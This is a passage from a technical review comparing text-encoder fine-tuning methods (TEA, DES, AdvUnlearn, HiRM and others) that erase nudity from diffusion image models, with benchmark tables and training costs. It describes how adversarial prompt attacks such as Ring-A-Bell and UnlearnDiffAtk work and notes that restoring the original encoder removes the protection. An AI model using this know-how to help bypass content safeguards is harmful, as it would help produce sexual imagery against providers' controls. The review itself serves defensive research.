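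By the same argument, padding could be a weak point. TEA's loss ignores the padding that Stable Diffusion 1.4 adds after the prompt, even though the U-Net receives the embeddings at those positions too. The low success rates suggest that the change in the encoder's weights carries over to the padding, but Farashah and colleagues don't test it separately.

### The choice of anchors and weights

Many of the anchors mention dresses, robes or swimwear, so TEA might work by learning to put clothes on people. To check this, Farashah and colleagues made a second set of anchors that only left out the explicit word, such as "woman standing at the beach" for "naked woman standing at the beach". The average ASR rose only from 1.14% to 2.50%, and the CLIP score stayed the same. They attribute the rise to anchors such as "a woman taking a bath", which don't mention nudity but describe scenes often associated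 with it.

The weights on the two loss terms matter more. The scores below come from 1,000 captions, for which the original model's CLIP score is 31.51.

| Weight on fooling the discriminator | Weight on preservation | Average ASR | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.41% | 30.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25% | 30.34 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.12% | 30.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 (default) | 1.14% | 30.65 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.87% | 30.70 |
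| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.96% | 30.97 |

As with AdvUnlearn's retain weight, more protection for ordinary images generally makes TEA less robust, but the trade-off is much milder. Even TEA's most aggressive setting loses only 1.5 points of CLIP score, compared with 2.3 for AdvUnlearn.

### DES: a chosen destination for every unsafe prompt

The older method, DES (Distorting Embedding Space), comes from *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025). DES uses 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from the sexual category of the CoPro dataset.

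Before training, DES assigns every unsafe prompt a target. It runs all the prompts through the original encoder and finds, for each unsafe output $u_i$, the safe output $s^*_i$ with the lowest cosine similarity to it. Ahn and Jung found that even these safe outputs had some similarity to $n$, the output for the word "nudity". They therefore subtract that direction:

$$t_i=s^*_i-200\,\frac{n}{\|n\|}$$

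Training then has three parts, including an unsafe loss and a neutralisation loss. The unsafe loss, $1-\text{sim}(\tilde{u}_i,t_i)$, pulls the current output $\tilde{u}_i$ for each unsafe prompt towards its target $t_i$. The neutralisation loss pulls the output for "nudity" towards the output for an empty prompt. This is meant to stop the Ring-A-Bell attack, which extracts a vector for nudity and searches for prompts with a similar encoding.

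The safe loss keeps safe prompts near their original outputs. It compares the current output with the original twice, once unchanged and once after adding the nudity direction to the current output. The second comparison makes the loss larger for prompts that have little to do with nudity and smaller for borderline ones, which Ahn and Jung describe as a way to protect clearly safe prompts more strongly. It probably also trains the encoder to remove some of the nudity direction from safe outputs, since doing so can lower the loss.

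TEA's anchors keep the scene of an unsafe request, so a request for a topless woman in a garden should still produce a woman in a garden. DES instead picks the least similar safe prompt, which in one of Ahn and Jung's examples leads to a painting of a fox. The fox may work just as well for a service that wants to refuse such requests, but a clothed person is a smaller error when a harmless prompt is wrongly treated as unsafe.

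### Does DES match AdvUnlearn under attack?

Ahn and Jung fitted four attacks to each model they tested:

| Attack | Original model | AdvUnlearn | DES |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 95.78% | 19.72% | 18.31% |
| CCE | 35.13% | 6.15% | 5.76% |
| MMA | 73.93% | 2.73% | 1.82% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.13% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The UnlearnDiffAtk rates are consistent with 26 and 28 successes out of 142. So an encoder trained only on readable prompts withstood the standard attack about as well as one trained against 30,000 steps of attack. This is the best evidence that an encoder can be made robust without an inner attack during training.

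AdvUnlearn's own search may still be useful. AdvUnlearn starts from a single word, so the search has to supply the variety that DES gets from thousands of written prompts and TEA gets from 50.

The CCE result may overstate DES's robustness. CCE made even the original model produce nudity only 35.13% of the time, and its 6.15% success rate against AdvUnlearn is far below the 39% to 66% that other papers report. A stronger run of the same attack might succeed much more often against DES too.

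Ahn and Jung suggest that training on readable prompts works because the encoder maps adversarial prompts to the same region of its output space as readable ones. The outputs for adversarial prompts were similar to the output for "nudity" before training, but the similarity was negative afterward, although none of those prompts had been in the training data. This explanation fits attacks like Ring-A-Bell, which search for prompts whose encoding is close to that of a prompt for nudity. An attacker who fits prompts to the new encoder can look for regions that training didn't reach, and the 18.31% rate for UnlearnDiffAtk shows that some remain.

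Against fixed adversarial prompts, DES had an average ASR of 0.52% and AdvUnlearn 1.44%. On MMA, which has by far the most prompts, DES allowed four successes out of 1,000 and AdvUnlearn 21. Farashah and colleagues found 15 for DES, which nearly closes the gap. (Their three rates for AdvUnlearn are identical to Ahn and Jung's, so both papers probably rely on one set of measurements.)

DES has a firmer lead in image quality. Its CLIP score was 25.52, compared with 23.82 for AdvUnlearn and 26.46 for the original model. All three are lower than in other papers, presumably because Ahn and Jung used a different version of CLIP. On ImageReward, which is trained on human preferences, the original model scored 0.155, DES −0.032 and AdvUnlearn −0.622.

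DES's results for other concepts are harder to judge. With extra training prompts about violence and illegal acts, DES had an average ASR of 1.88% over six kinds of harmful content, compared with 5.13% for AdvUnlearn. But AdvUnlearn's FID and CLIP score in that test are identical to those of its nudity encoder, so it had apparently not been trained on violence.

Ahn and Jung report that DES has an ASR of 2% for Van Gogh's style, the same as AdvUnlearn. Farashah and colleagues found that DES barely changed the images for prompts naming Van Gogh, with an LPIPS distance of 0.16 compared with 0.40 for AdvUnlearn. These results are hard to reconcile if they describe the same encoder, so the two groups may have trained DES differently.

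### Safe-CLIP and other uses of paired prompts

Safe-CLIP (2024) is a forerunner of both methods. It fine-tunes CLIP on a large dataset to remove unsafe concepts. Like them, it uses no attack search, but it is far less robust. Fixed adversarial prompts succeeded against it 55.96% of the time in Farashah and colleagues' test, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 77.46% of the time in Ahn and Jung's test.

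Safe-CLIP barely changes ordinary images, with a CLIP score of 31.10 against the original 31.45. This gentler change might explain part of the difference in robustness between Safe-CLIP and TEA, but it can't explain all of it. At its gentlest setting, TEA had an average ASR of 4.96% while losing only slightly more CLIP score than Safe-CLIP (0.54 points instead of 0.35). How a method uses its safe and unsafe examples evidently matters a great deal.

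*Buster* (2024) borrows from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a network to respond in a hidden way to a trigger. It trains the text encoder to treat the meaning of an unsafe prompt as the trigger, in order to prevent the unsafe image. *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) leaves the encoder unchanged and trains a separate network, the Embedding Sanitizer, to clean the encoder's output. The sanitizer learns from pairs of words, such as "nude" and "dressed", placed in randomly generated prompts. It also scores the inappropriate content it finds, so a developer can inspect its decisions.

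### Models with several text encoders

Stable Diffusion 3.5 has three text encoders, two from CLIP and one from T5, and a transformer instead of a U-Net. Farashah and colleagues trained all three encoders, each against its own discriminator. This reduced the average ASR from 42.79% to 7.49%, while DES reduced it only to 24.86%.

TEA's greater robustness came with a loss of image quality. Its CLIP score fell by 1.12 points, compared with 0.13 for DES. DES therefore made a much gentler change, and a stronger setting might have narrowed the gap in robustness. In Ahn and Jung's test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, DES reduced the average ASR from 37.61% to 14.10%, a larger relative fall than Farashah and colleagues found, though the two papers used partly different prompts.

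Yin and colleagues trained only the smaller of SD-XL's two encoders, which halved the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity but left open how much training both would help. Ahn and Jung used DES to train both, and the share fell by two thirds, from 31.12% to 10.43%. The methods and test conditions differ, but the larger drop is what one would expect if the untrained encoder had still been passing on the concept. After DES training, P4D's prompts still produced nudity 25.74% of the time on SD-XL, compared with 0.74% on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

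### Keeping the meaning stable

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, also fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder against attacks, but they had no wish to erase anything. Their method, LEAF, protects against changes to individual characters:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{c}\ \max_{c'}\ \left\|T(c)-T_{\theta}(c')\right\|_2^2$$

$T$ is CLIP's single vector for a whole caption, and $c'$ is the caption $c$ with one character changed. The inner attack searches for the change that moves the output furthest, and training moves that output back to the original encoder's output for $c$. The attack cannot create new English words, because an encoder shouldn't treat "bear" and "beer" as the same.

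The search is much simpler than AdvUnlearn's. It tries a space at 50 random positions in the caption and keeps the most damaging position. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the most damaging one. The attack uses only the encoder's output, so no gradient passes through an image model.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two single-character edits to each caption, chosen to do the most damage, lowered the CLIP score from 31.50 to 22.96 with the original encoder, but only from 31.00 to 25.23 with LEAF. The edited captions also triggered the model's nudity filter less often with LEAF (0.62%) than with the original encoder (2.16%) or Safe-CLIP (1.08%). Abad Rocamora and colleagues found this surprising.

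This isn't erasure, because the captions were harmless to begin with and the filter probably responded to images that had drifted from them. LEAF should preserve the meaning of an explicit caption by the same mechanism that keeps a harmless one harmless. It could still be a useful first step, because later erasure training would have fewer cases to cover if the encoder already grouped misspellings with the correct word.

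LEAF also provides a comparison that is missing for AdvUnlearn. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained one encoder on random character changes and another on the worst changes found among the 50 positions and 50 characters. They then measured how accurately CLIP classified news articles when an attacker could change one character. Accuracy was 44.5% before training, 54.4% after training on random changes and 63.2% after training with the search, so random changes gave about half of the improvement. The equivalent test for AdvUnlearn would put a random prefix in front of "nudity" at every training step, without the 30 steps of optimisation.

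## Plugging the trained encoder into other image models

Plug-in transfer means loading an encoder trained with one image model into another, without further training. If it worked everywhere, a developer could run AdvUnlearn once and protect every model that uses the same encoder. In the tests so far, the encoder that Zhang and colleagues trained with Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase nudity works just as well in version 1.5, but much less well in two models that other people fine-tuned.

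### What has to match

The two models must use the same tokenizer, because the encoder looks up each token's vector by its ID number. They must also use the same encoder architecture, or the weights won't fit. The encoder's output must have the width that the denoiser's projection matrices accept, which is 768 numbers per token in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The denoiser must also take its input from the same encoder layer in both models, since some image models use the last layer's output and others the next-to-last.

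An encoder with the wrong architecture or width usually causes an error as soon as the model loads or runs. Taking the encoder's output from the wrong layer is harder to notice because the model still generates images. If the denoiser uses the next-to-last layer's output, anything the last layer learned about suppressing nudity has no effect on the image.

The table lists the encoders in the main Stable Diffusion versions and in FLUX.1-dev, a Black Forest Labs model with a transformer denoiser. A summary vector is a single vector for the whole prompt, taken from CLIP's output at the end-of-text token.

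| Image model | Text encoders | Output width | What the denoiser reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 768 | Last layer |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 1,024 | Next-to-last layer |
| SD-XL | CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 768 and 1,280 | Next-to-last layer of both, plus a summary vector from bigG |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14, T5-XXL | 768, 1,280 and 4,096 | Next-to-last layer of both CLIP encoders, their summary vectors, and T5's last layer |
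| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP ViT-L/14, T5-XXL | 768 and 4,096 | CLIP's summary vector and T5's last layer |

An encoder trained with Stable Diffusion 1.4 fits version 1.5 and most models fine-tuned from either, but not version 2.x. In SD-XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, it can replace one encoder, but the others still pass on the concept. The denoiser also uses the output of a different layer from the one used in training. FLUX.1-dev uses only the encoder's summary vector. Encoders trained with Stable Diffusion 3.5 can work better in FLUX.1-dev, because two of the three fit it.

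### The nudity encoder in three related models

Zhang and colleagues loaded the AdvUnlearn encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5, DreamShaper and Protogen. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 were both trained further from version 1.2, with 1.5 trained for longer. DreamShaper and Protogen are community models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion. Each arrow in the table goes from the result with the model's own encoder to the result with the AdvUnlearn encoder. The first row repeats the result for the model used in training.

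| Image model | ASR | Relative fall in ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% → 21.13% | 79% | 16.70 → 19.34 | 0.311 → 0.290 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% → 16.20% | 83% | 16.86 → 19.27 | 0.311 → 0.289 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% → 61.27% | 32% | 23.01 → 27.40 | 0.312 → 0.295 |
| Protogen | 83.10% → 42.96% | 48% | 20.63 → 24.47 | 0.314 → 0.298 |

The relative fall is the drop in the attack success rate (ASR) divided by the original rate. For version 1.5, it is

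$$\frac{95.74-16.20}{95.74}\approx0.83$$

The AdvUnlearn encoder did slightly better in version 1.5 than in version 1.4, but the difference is about seven prompts and could easily be chance. The drop in protection in the other two models is real, with 87 of 142 attacks succeeding on DreamShaper and 61 on Protogen, compared with 23 on version 1.5.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the encoder remains effective in DreamShaper and Protogen "without sacrificing utility significantly". This is generous, at least for DreamShaper, where the swap raised FID by 4.39 and removed a third of the successful attacks, compared with 2.41 and five sixths in version 1.5. The CLIP score fell by 0.016 or 0.017 in the fine-tuned models, slightly less than the 0.022 in version 1.5, so their pictures still followed the prompts about as well as expected from the original test.

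### Why fine-tuned models lose protection

Zhang and colleagues say the results are weaker because DreamShaper and Protogen differ more from version 1.4 than version 1.5 does. This is probably right, but it doesn't show which difference matters.

One candidate is that the fine-tuned denoiser reads the same vectors differently. AdvUnlearn trains the encoder $T_\theta$ to keep unsafe prompts out of $H$, the set of outputs that make the U-Net of version 1.4 draw nudity. The corresponding set for DreamShaper's U-Net, $H'$, plays no part in the training, so an output can be safe in version 1.4 and unsafe in DreamShaper:

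$$T_\theta(c)\notin H\quad\text{but}\quad T_\theta(c)\in H'$$

For example, fine-tuning a U-Net on many glamour portraits could teach it to draw bare skin for a prompt that mentions only a woman, and an encoder that preserves the meaning of "woman" can't prevent that.

The fine-tuned models may also have had their own text encoders, since people who fine-tune Stable Diffusion sometimes train the encoder along with the U-Net. If DreamShaper was trained this way, the swap replaced an encoder that matched its U-Net with one derived from OpenAI's original. That alone could make pictures worse, which would help explain the larger rise in FID. Loading OpenAI's unmodified encoder into DreamShaper would separate this effect from that of the erasure, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

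A third possibility is that the nudity detector makes more mistakes on some models' pictures than on others'. Nobody has checked this for DreamShaper or Protogen, but a check on FLUX.1-dev, described below, found a large effect.

### Did the attacker start again on each model?

The attack UnlearnDiffAtk normally optimises its prompts against the model under test. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether they optimised new prompts for each of the three models or reused those from version 1.4. They give the number of tokens, rounds and sampled time steps for the attack, but don't describe a separate procedure for the transfer test.

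The success rates in the table are directly comparable if the prompts were optimised afresh for each model. If old prompts were reused, an attacker who optimised prompts against DreamShaper itself would probably succeed more than 61% of the time, and even the good result for version 1.5 would be too optimistic.

The rates for the unprotected models are weak evidence that the attack prompts were reused without being adapted to each model. On a model without erasure, an attacker who can choose five tokens to add should get nudity from almost any of these prompts. Yet 14 of 142 attacks failed on the original DreamShaper and 24 on the original Protogen. The prompts come from a set selected to work on version 1.4, so we would expect some to fail on other models if they weren't adapted. But the fine-tuned models might also be harder to push towards nudity on those prompts.

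### An encoder trained with less help from the denoiser

Yin and colleagues repeated the test with S-GRACE, which also trains the encoder of version 1.4 against adversarial embeddings. They report the same success rates for the unprotected models as the AdvUnlearn paper, so they probably copied those figures. It is unclear here too whether the attack started from scratch on each model.

| Image model | ASR with AdvUnlearn's encoder | ASR with S-GRACE's encoder |
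|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 21.13% | 12.68% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16.20% | 22.70% |
| DreamShaper | 61.27% | 43.97% |
| Protogen | 42.96% | 23.24% |

S-GRACE's encoder also lost protection in DreamShaper, but it kept more than AdvUnlearn's in both fine-tuned models. The differences, about 25 prompts for DreamShaper and 28 for Protogen, are probably too large to be due to chance.

The training losses may explain this. AdvUnlearn's loss depends on one particular U-Net, so the encoder may learn outputs that are harmless only with that U-Net. S-GRACE's erasure loss involves only the encoder, and outputs far from "nudity" in the encoder's own space seem more likely to be safe with other denoisers too.

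The image-quality results make this comparison less reliable. In version 1.4, S-GRACE's encoder lowered the CLIP score by 1.90 points and raised FID from 14.05 to 15.01. In version 1.5, it lowered the CLIP score by only 0.64 points and improved FID from 13.90 to 12.27. The two versions are very similar, and AdvUnlearn's encoder affected them almost identically, so the large difference for S-GRACE is surprising. Yin and colleagues may have transferred a more gently trained encoder than the one in their main results. One of their gentler settings gave an FID of 11.98 and a CLIP score of 30.97 in version 1.4, close to the 12.27 and 30.75 in the transfer test.

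### Replacing one of two encoders in FLUX.1-dev

FLUX.1-dev is a harder case because CLIP supplies only a summary vector, while T5 supplies the vectors for individual tokens. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) replaced the CLIP encoder and left T5 unchanged.

Their method, HiRM, trains only the first layer of the encoder but measures the loss at the last one. For prompts that name nudity, the version they transferred minimises

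$$\frac{1}{77}\sum_{t=1}^{77}\left\|h_t-s\,\hat{r}_t\right\|_2^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the encoder's final output at position $t$, $\hat{r}_t$ is a random vector of length one, and $s$ sets the strength. The encoder learns to map words such as "naked" and "topless" to noise. HiRM uses neither an attack search nor a retain set. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 78.17% to 22.54%.

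Lee and colleagues compared the HiRM encoder in FLUX.1-dev with one edited by DIFF-QUICKFIX, a fast method that changes a single matrix in the first layer. They used Ring-A-Bell prompts of three lengths.

| Prompts | Original FLUX.1-dev | DIFF-QUICKFIX | HiRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, 16 tokens | 88.42% | 57.89% | 37.89% |
| Ring-A-Bell, 38 tokens | 87.37% | 51.58% | 38.95% |
| Ring-A-Bell, 77 tokens | 87.37% | 64.21% | 44.21% |
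| MMA | 25.40% | 12.20% | 9.70% |
| I2P | 4.49% | 4.44% | 3.23% |

HiRM's encoder cut the success of the adversarial prompts by about half or more, and the CLIP score for ordinary captions stayed at 0.308. This is a surprisingly strong effect for a change to one vector per prompt, but the reduction on the unoptimised I2P prompts was only 28%.

The gap could come from how attackers make the adversarial prompts. Ring-A-Bell fits its strings to CLIP's encoding, and they may carry much less meaning in T5's, so changing CLIP removes most of the signal. Both encoders can represent an ordinary explicit sentence, so T5 can still pass its meaning to the denoiser. Prompts optimised against T5 would probably also get past the defence through T5, though Lee and colleagues don't test this.

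They take DIFF-QUICKFIX's weaker results as evidence that transferring well is a distinct advantage of HiRM. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because DIFF-QUICKFIX was already less robust in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 53.52% of the time. Its encoder should therefore be less robust in other models too, even if nothing is lost in the transfer.

### Replacing both encoders

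Farashah and colleagues replaced both text encoders in FLUX.1-dev, T5 as well as CLIP. They used the CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL encoders that they had trained with TEA for Stable Diffusion 3.5, without further training. They did the same with encoders that they had trained with DES.

| Encoders | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.90% | 72.15% | 58.68% | 66.24% |
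| DES | 13.00% | 65.82% | 16.53% | 31.78% |
| TEA | 12.20% | 48.10% | 13.22% | 24.51% |

These are fixed sets of adversarial prompts, so they are easier to withstand than an attack fitted to FLUX.1-dev. Farashah and colleagues also don't report FID or CLIP score for the model with the new encoders. Their sample images look good, but we don't know how much the new encoders degrade ordinary images.

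Ring-A-Bell accounts for 5.9 of the 7.3 points by which TEA leads DES on average. The Ring-A-Bell rates are consistent with a set of only 79 prompts, of which 38 succeeded against TEA and 52 against DES. On MMA, which has 1,000 prompts, the number that succeeded differed by eight.

TEA cut the average ASR by 82% in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but by only 63% after the move to FLUX.1-dev. DES's reduction rose from 42% to 52%, possibly because DES had left much of the concept in the ViT-bigG encoder, which FLUX.1-dev doesn't use. This is a guess, since no one has tested the three encoders separately.

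The results aren't directly comparable with HiRM's. MMA prompts made the original FLUX.1-dev produce nudity 67.90% of the time in this test but 25.40% in Lee and colleagues' test. The rates for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 on MMA also differed (93.20% and 67.90%), so the two groups may have counted nudity differently.

### A second judge

TEA's rate of 48.10% on Ring-A-Bell is so much higher than its other two rates that Farashah and colleagues examined the images counted in it. The people in the examples they show are clothed, and NudeNet had flagged bare shoulders, midriffs and upper chests.

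A second program, LlavaGuard, then evaluated the same images. It is a vision-language model fine-tuned to rate images as safe or unsafe and to name a category of harm. An attack counted as successful if LlavaGuard rated the image unsafe because of nudity or sexual content.

| Prompts | Original, NudeNet | Original, LlavaGuard | TEA, NudeNet | TEA, LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.90% | 11.50% | 12.20% | 0.30% |
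| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15% | 46.84% | 48.10% | 16.46% |
| P4D | 58.68% | 20.66% | 13.22% | 0.83% |

The transfer looks much better when successful attacks are counted with LlavaGuard rather than NudeNet. TEA removed a third of the successful Ring-A-Bell attacks according to NudeNet, and nearly two thirds according to LlavaGuard. LlavaGuard also detected almost no remaining successful attacks on MMA or P4D.

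LlavaGuard may flag too few images, though. It flagged only 115 of the original model's 1,000 MMA images, while NudeNet flagged 679. Part of that gap arises because Farashah and colleagues used a lower NudeNet threshold for MMA (0.45 instead of 0.6), which flags more images. But it seems unlikely that the more than 500 images that only NudeNet flagged were all harmless. The true rates probably lie between the two detectors' figures, and people would need to label a sample of the images to estimate them.

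The LlavaGuard results cover only the original model and TEA, so they can't confirm TEA's lead over DES. If most of the Ring-A-Bell rate for both methods comes from NudeNet's false alarms, that lead could shrink or grow. Changing the evaluator has altered a ranking before, when Lee and colleagues compared HiRM with RECE, a method that edits the U-Net. The two scored about the same on nudity under NudeNet, but a multimodal language model rated HiRM clearly higher.

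The same doubt applies to the fine-tuned models. Farashah and colleagues suggest that FLUX.1-dev's realistic skin texture and higher resolution may trigger NudeNet more often. DreamShaper and Protogen can also produce detailed, realistic skin, so part of the 61.27% and 42.96% may be false alarms. The original models' rates would then also be too high, and the relative reductions could be larger or smaller than the table shows.

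### Combining the encoder with an edited denoiser

A developer can also plug a trained encoder into a model whose denoiser has already been modified to erase a concept. Lee and colleagues tested this in FLUX.1-dev with ESD and EraseAnything, a method designed for that model. On the 16-token Ring-A-Bell prompts, adding the HiRM encoder reduced the attack success rate from 41.05% to 12.63% for ESD and from 29.47% to 3.16% for EraseAnything. The CLIP score fell by at most 0.001.

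Combining a trained encoder with a trained U-Net can do more damage when they erase different things. Lee and colleagues paired an encoder trained to erase nudity with a Stable Diffusion U-Net trained to erase 50 celebrities. Both erasures still worked, but the share of images in which a classifier recognised other celebrities fell from 88.48% to 79.30%. The U-Net had been trained to preserve those faces using the original encoder's outputs, which the new encoder changed.

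### Putting the original encoder back

Anyone who has the weights can reverse the swap by loading the original encoder again. When people download and run a model themselves, the trained encoder only protects users who choose to keep it. This is much less of a problem for a hosted service, whose users can send prompts but can't replace files. Lee and colleagues therefore intend their method for deployments that a provider or platform controls, and Farashah and colleagues exclude attackers who modify the weights.

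## What the training costs

AdvUnlearn takes about 22 hours to train on one graphics card, and the attack search uses almost nine tenths of that time. Zhang and colleagues timed its training iterations on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. An iteration took 78.57 seconds with 30 attack steps and 12.13 seconds with one. If all attack steps take equally long, each one takes

$$\frac{78.57-12.13}{29}\approx2.29\ \text{seconds}$$

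and everything else in the iteration takes $12.13-2.29=9.84$ seconds. An iteration with $K$ attack steps should therefore take about $9.84+2.29K$ seconds. The rows for 0 and 10 steps below are estimates from this formula.

| Attack steps | Time per iteration | Time for 1,000 iterations | Share spent on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 s | 2.7 h | 0% |
| 1 | 12.1 s | 3.4 h | 19% |
| 10 | 32.7 s | 9.1 h | 70% |
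| 30 | 78.6 s | 21.8 h | 87% |

Zhang and colleagues' rule that a $K$-step attack takes nearly $K$ times as much computation overestimates the increase here. A 30-step attack makes each iteration only eight times as long, because the rest of the iteration is already slow.

The AdvUnlearn paper has no control encoder trained with the retain set but without the attack search. Going by the first row, training one would take less than three hours on one GPU.

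### Why a smaller network doesn't make an iteration cheap

Even when AdvUnlearn trains only the text encoder, its gradients pass back through the whole U-Net. For a single layer $y=Wx$ and a loss $L$, this backward pass can involve two products:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=W^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y},\qquad\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,x^{\top}$$

Backpropagation through a linear layer $y = Wx$ requires two matrix products. The first passes the gradient back to earlier layers, and the second gives the gradient for the weights $W$. Each takes about as much arithmetic as computing $y$. Freezing the layer removes only the second product, so a forward and backward pass through a frozen U-Net still takes about two thirds of the computation needed to train it.

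Even this saving doesn't apply to the attack steps. They change only the prefix, so they take the same amount of computation whether the program then updates the encoder or the U-Net. With 30 attack steps, they make up 87% of the iteration.

Computing the gradients may not be the slowest part of training. ESD repeats its partial denoising for every training example. Some other methods generate a fixed set of images in advance, as *Erased but Not Forgotten* explains. Eval-Learn uses 50 steps for ESD's denoising by default. Stopping at a random point would take 25 steps on average, or 50 runs of the U-Net, since guidance requires two runs per step. The attack loss needs only two predictions and one backward pass, which is roughly the work of three runs.

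Zhang and colleagues don't say whether every attack step repeats the partial denoising, but the timings suggest that it does. ESD's published time of 0.7 to 1 hour for 1,000 iterations is 2.5 to 3.6 seconds per iteration, including the denoising, and an attack step takes nearly as long. If so, most of AdvUnlearn's 22 hours goes into preparing noisy latents. Reusing one latent for several attack steps would save much of that time, but the attack might then find a prefix that works only on that latent.

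The other 9.84 seconds cover the erasure loss on one prompt and the retain loss on five. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the retain loss adds time but don't measure how much. Eval-Learn can apply the retain loss less often, which would shorten training but protect ordinary images less.

A search for adversarial prompts can be much cheaper if it avoids running the U-Net. RECE, which edits the U-Net's cross-attention matrices, looks for a vector $c$ that the edited matrix $W$ treats as the original matrix $W_o$ treated the concept's vector $c_e$:

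$$\min_{c}\ \|Wc-W_oc_e\|_2^2+\lambda\|c\|_2^2$$

The solution has a closed form, $c=(W^{\top}W+\lambda I)^{-1}W^{\top}W_oc_e$. *UnHype* lists a total training time of 0.38 minutes (about 23 seconds) for RECE. However, the search only matches the concept in the cross-attention matrices, which doesn't guarantee that the whole model will generate it.

### One attack step instead of thirty

The fast version of AdvUnlearn uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that researchers developed for image classifiers:

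$$\delta=\delta_0-\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c_e+\delta_0)\big)$$

Here $\delta_0$ is a random prefix, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the plus sign puts the prefix in front of the concept phrase. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so each of the prefix's 768 numbers moves by $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the attack loss.

The FGSM step is optimal if the loss is linear. Close to $\delta_0$, the loss changes by about $g\cdot(\delta-\delta_0)$, where $g$ is the gradient. If no coordinate of $\delta$ may change by more than $\alpha$, the largest possible decrease under this approximation is $\alpha\sum_i|g_i|$, and FGSM achieves it. Where the loss curves, a search with many small steps can do better because it recalculates the gradient after each one.

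With the one-step attack, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 21.13% to 28.87%, and FID rose from 19.34 to 19.92. The difference in ASR is 11 successful attacks out of 142. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference is

$$0.077\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.211\times0.789}{142}+\frac{0.289\times0.711}{142}}=0.077\pm0.100$$

so the longer search might have made no difference at all. But both encoders presumably faced the same prompts, and results for each prompt would allow a sharper test. If every prompt that beat the 30-step encoder also beat the fast one, the 11 extra successes would be strong evidence that the longer search helps. If each encoder failed on many prompts that the other withstood, the evidence would be weak. Zhang and colleagues report only the totals.

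The AdvUnlearn paper gives a step size of 0.001 for the 30-step search but no separate value for the faster, one-step FGSM version. If FGSM uses the same value, its single step hardly changes the prefix, and the encoder in effect trains against random prefixes. Much of AdvUnlearn's robustness would then come from varying the prompt rather than from optimising it.

Image classifiers trained against one-step attacks can learn to resist those attacks while remaining vulnerable to longer ones. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because the 28.87% was measured with UnlearnDiffAtk, a much longer attack.

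Li and colleagues use a different shortcut in AEGIS. They found that a single step didn't bring their optimised erasure target close enough to the concept, so they take one step per training iteration, starting from the vector left by the previous iteration. They update the adversarial prompt the same way. Each iteration needs little compute, but the search can build on hundreds of earlier steps. The attacks are probably less varied than they would be with fresh random starts.

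The fast version of AdvUnlearn seems the better place to start for a developer trying it on a new concept. The full search takes 18 hours longer, and one pair of runs isn't enough to establish that it helps.

### Fifteen hours or thirty?

Published training times for AdvUnlearn differ by a factor of two, even for what appears to be the same 30-step version.

| Source of the timing | AdvUnlearn | Fast version | ESD |
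|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 21.8 h | 3.4 h | not reported |
| Li and colleagues | 31.2 h | 5.4 h | 1.0 h |
| *Erased but Not Forgotten* | 30 h | 7 h | about 1 h |
| Farashah and colleagues | about 15 h | not reported | 0.7 h |

Yin and colleagues' 1,170 minutes, or 19.5 hours, falls within this range.

Farashah and colleagues don't report the hardware or settings behind their 15-hour figure. They trained their own method, TEA, on an A100, which is generally faster than an A6000 for this kind of work. If they also timed AdvUnlearn on an A100, the faster card could explain why their figure is lower than 21.8 hours. Li and colleagues also used an RTX A6000 but needed 31.2 hours, apparently for the U-Net version, so hardware can't explain every difference. The number of denoising steps and the numerical precision also affect the time, and Eval-Learn defaults to half precision,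 which is usually faster.

*UnHype* gives a much lower time for AdvUnlearn, 146.62 minutes (2.4 hours), taken from the STEREO paper. This figure is probably for the fast version. A faster GPU is unlikely to explain the difference, because the same list gives 41.27 minutes for ESD, almost exactly Farashah and colleagues' 0.7 hours. Their 15 hours for AdvUnlearn is also 6.1 times the 2.4 hours, close to the ratio of 6.5 between Zhang and colleagues' two versions.

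These disagreements are small compared with the gap between AdvUnlearn and the later encoder methods. Farashah and colleagues list training times of about 90 seconds for DES and 5 seconds for TEA, which makes AdvUnlearn 600 times slower than DES and more than 10,000 times slower than TEA. A single AdvUnlearn iteration on Zhang and colleagues' GPU takes about 16 times as long as TEA's entire training. DES and TEA compute their losses from the encoder's output, so they never run the U-Net, and TEA makes only about 16 updates.

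The short training times don't include writing the prompt pairs, though for TEA a language model can write them in minutes. According to Farashah and colleagues, DES also needs a lot of memory to search its pairs for targets.

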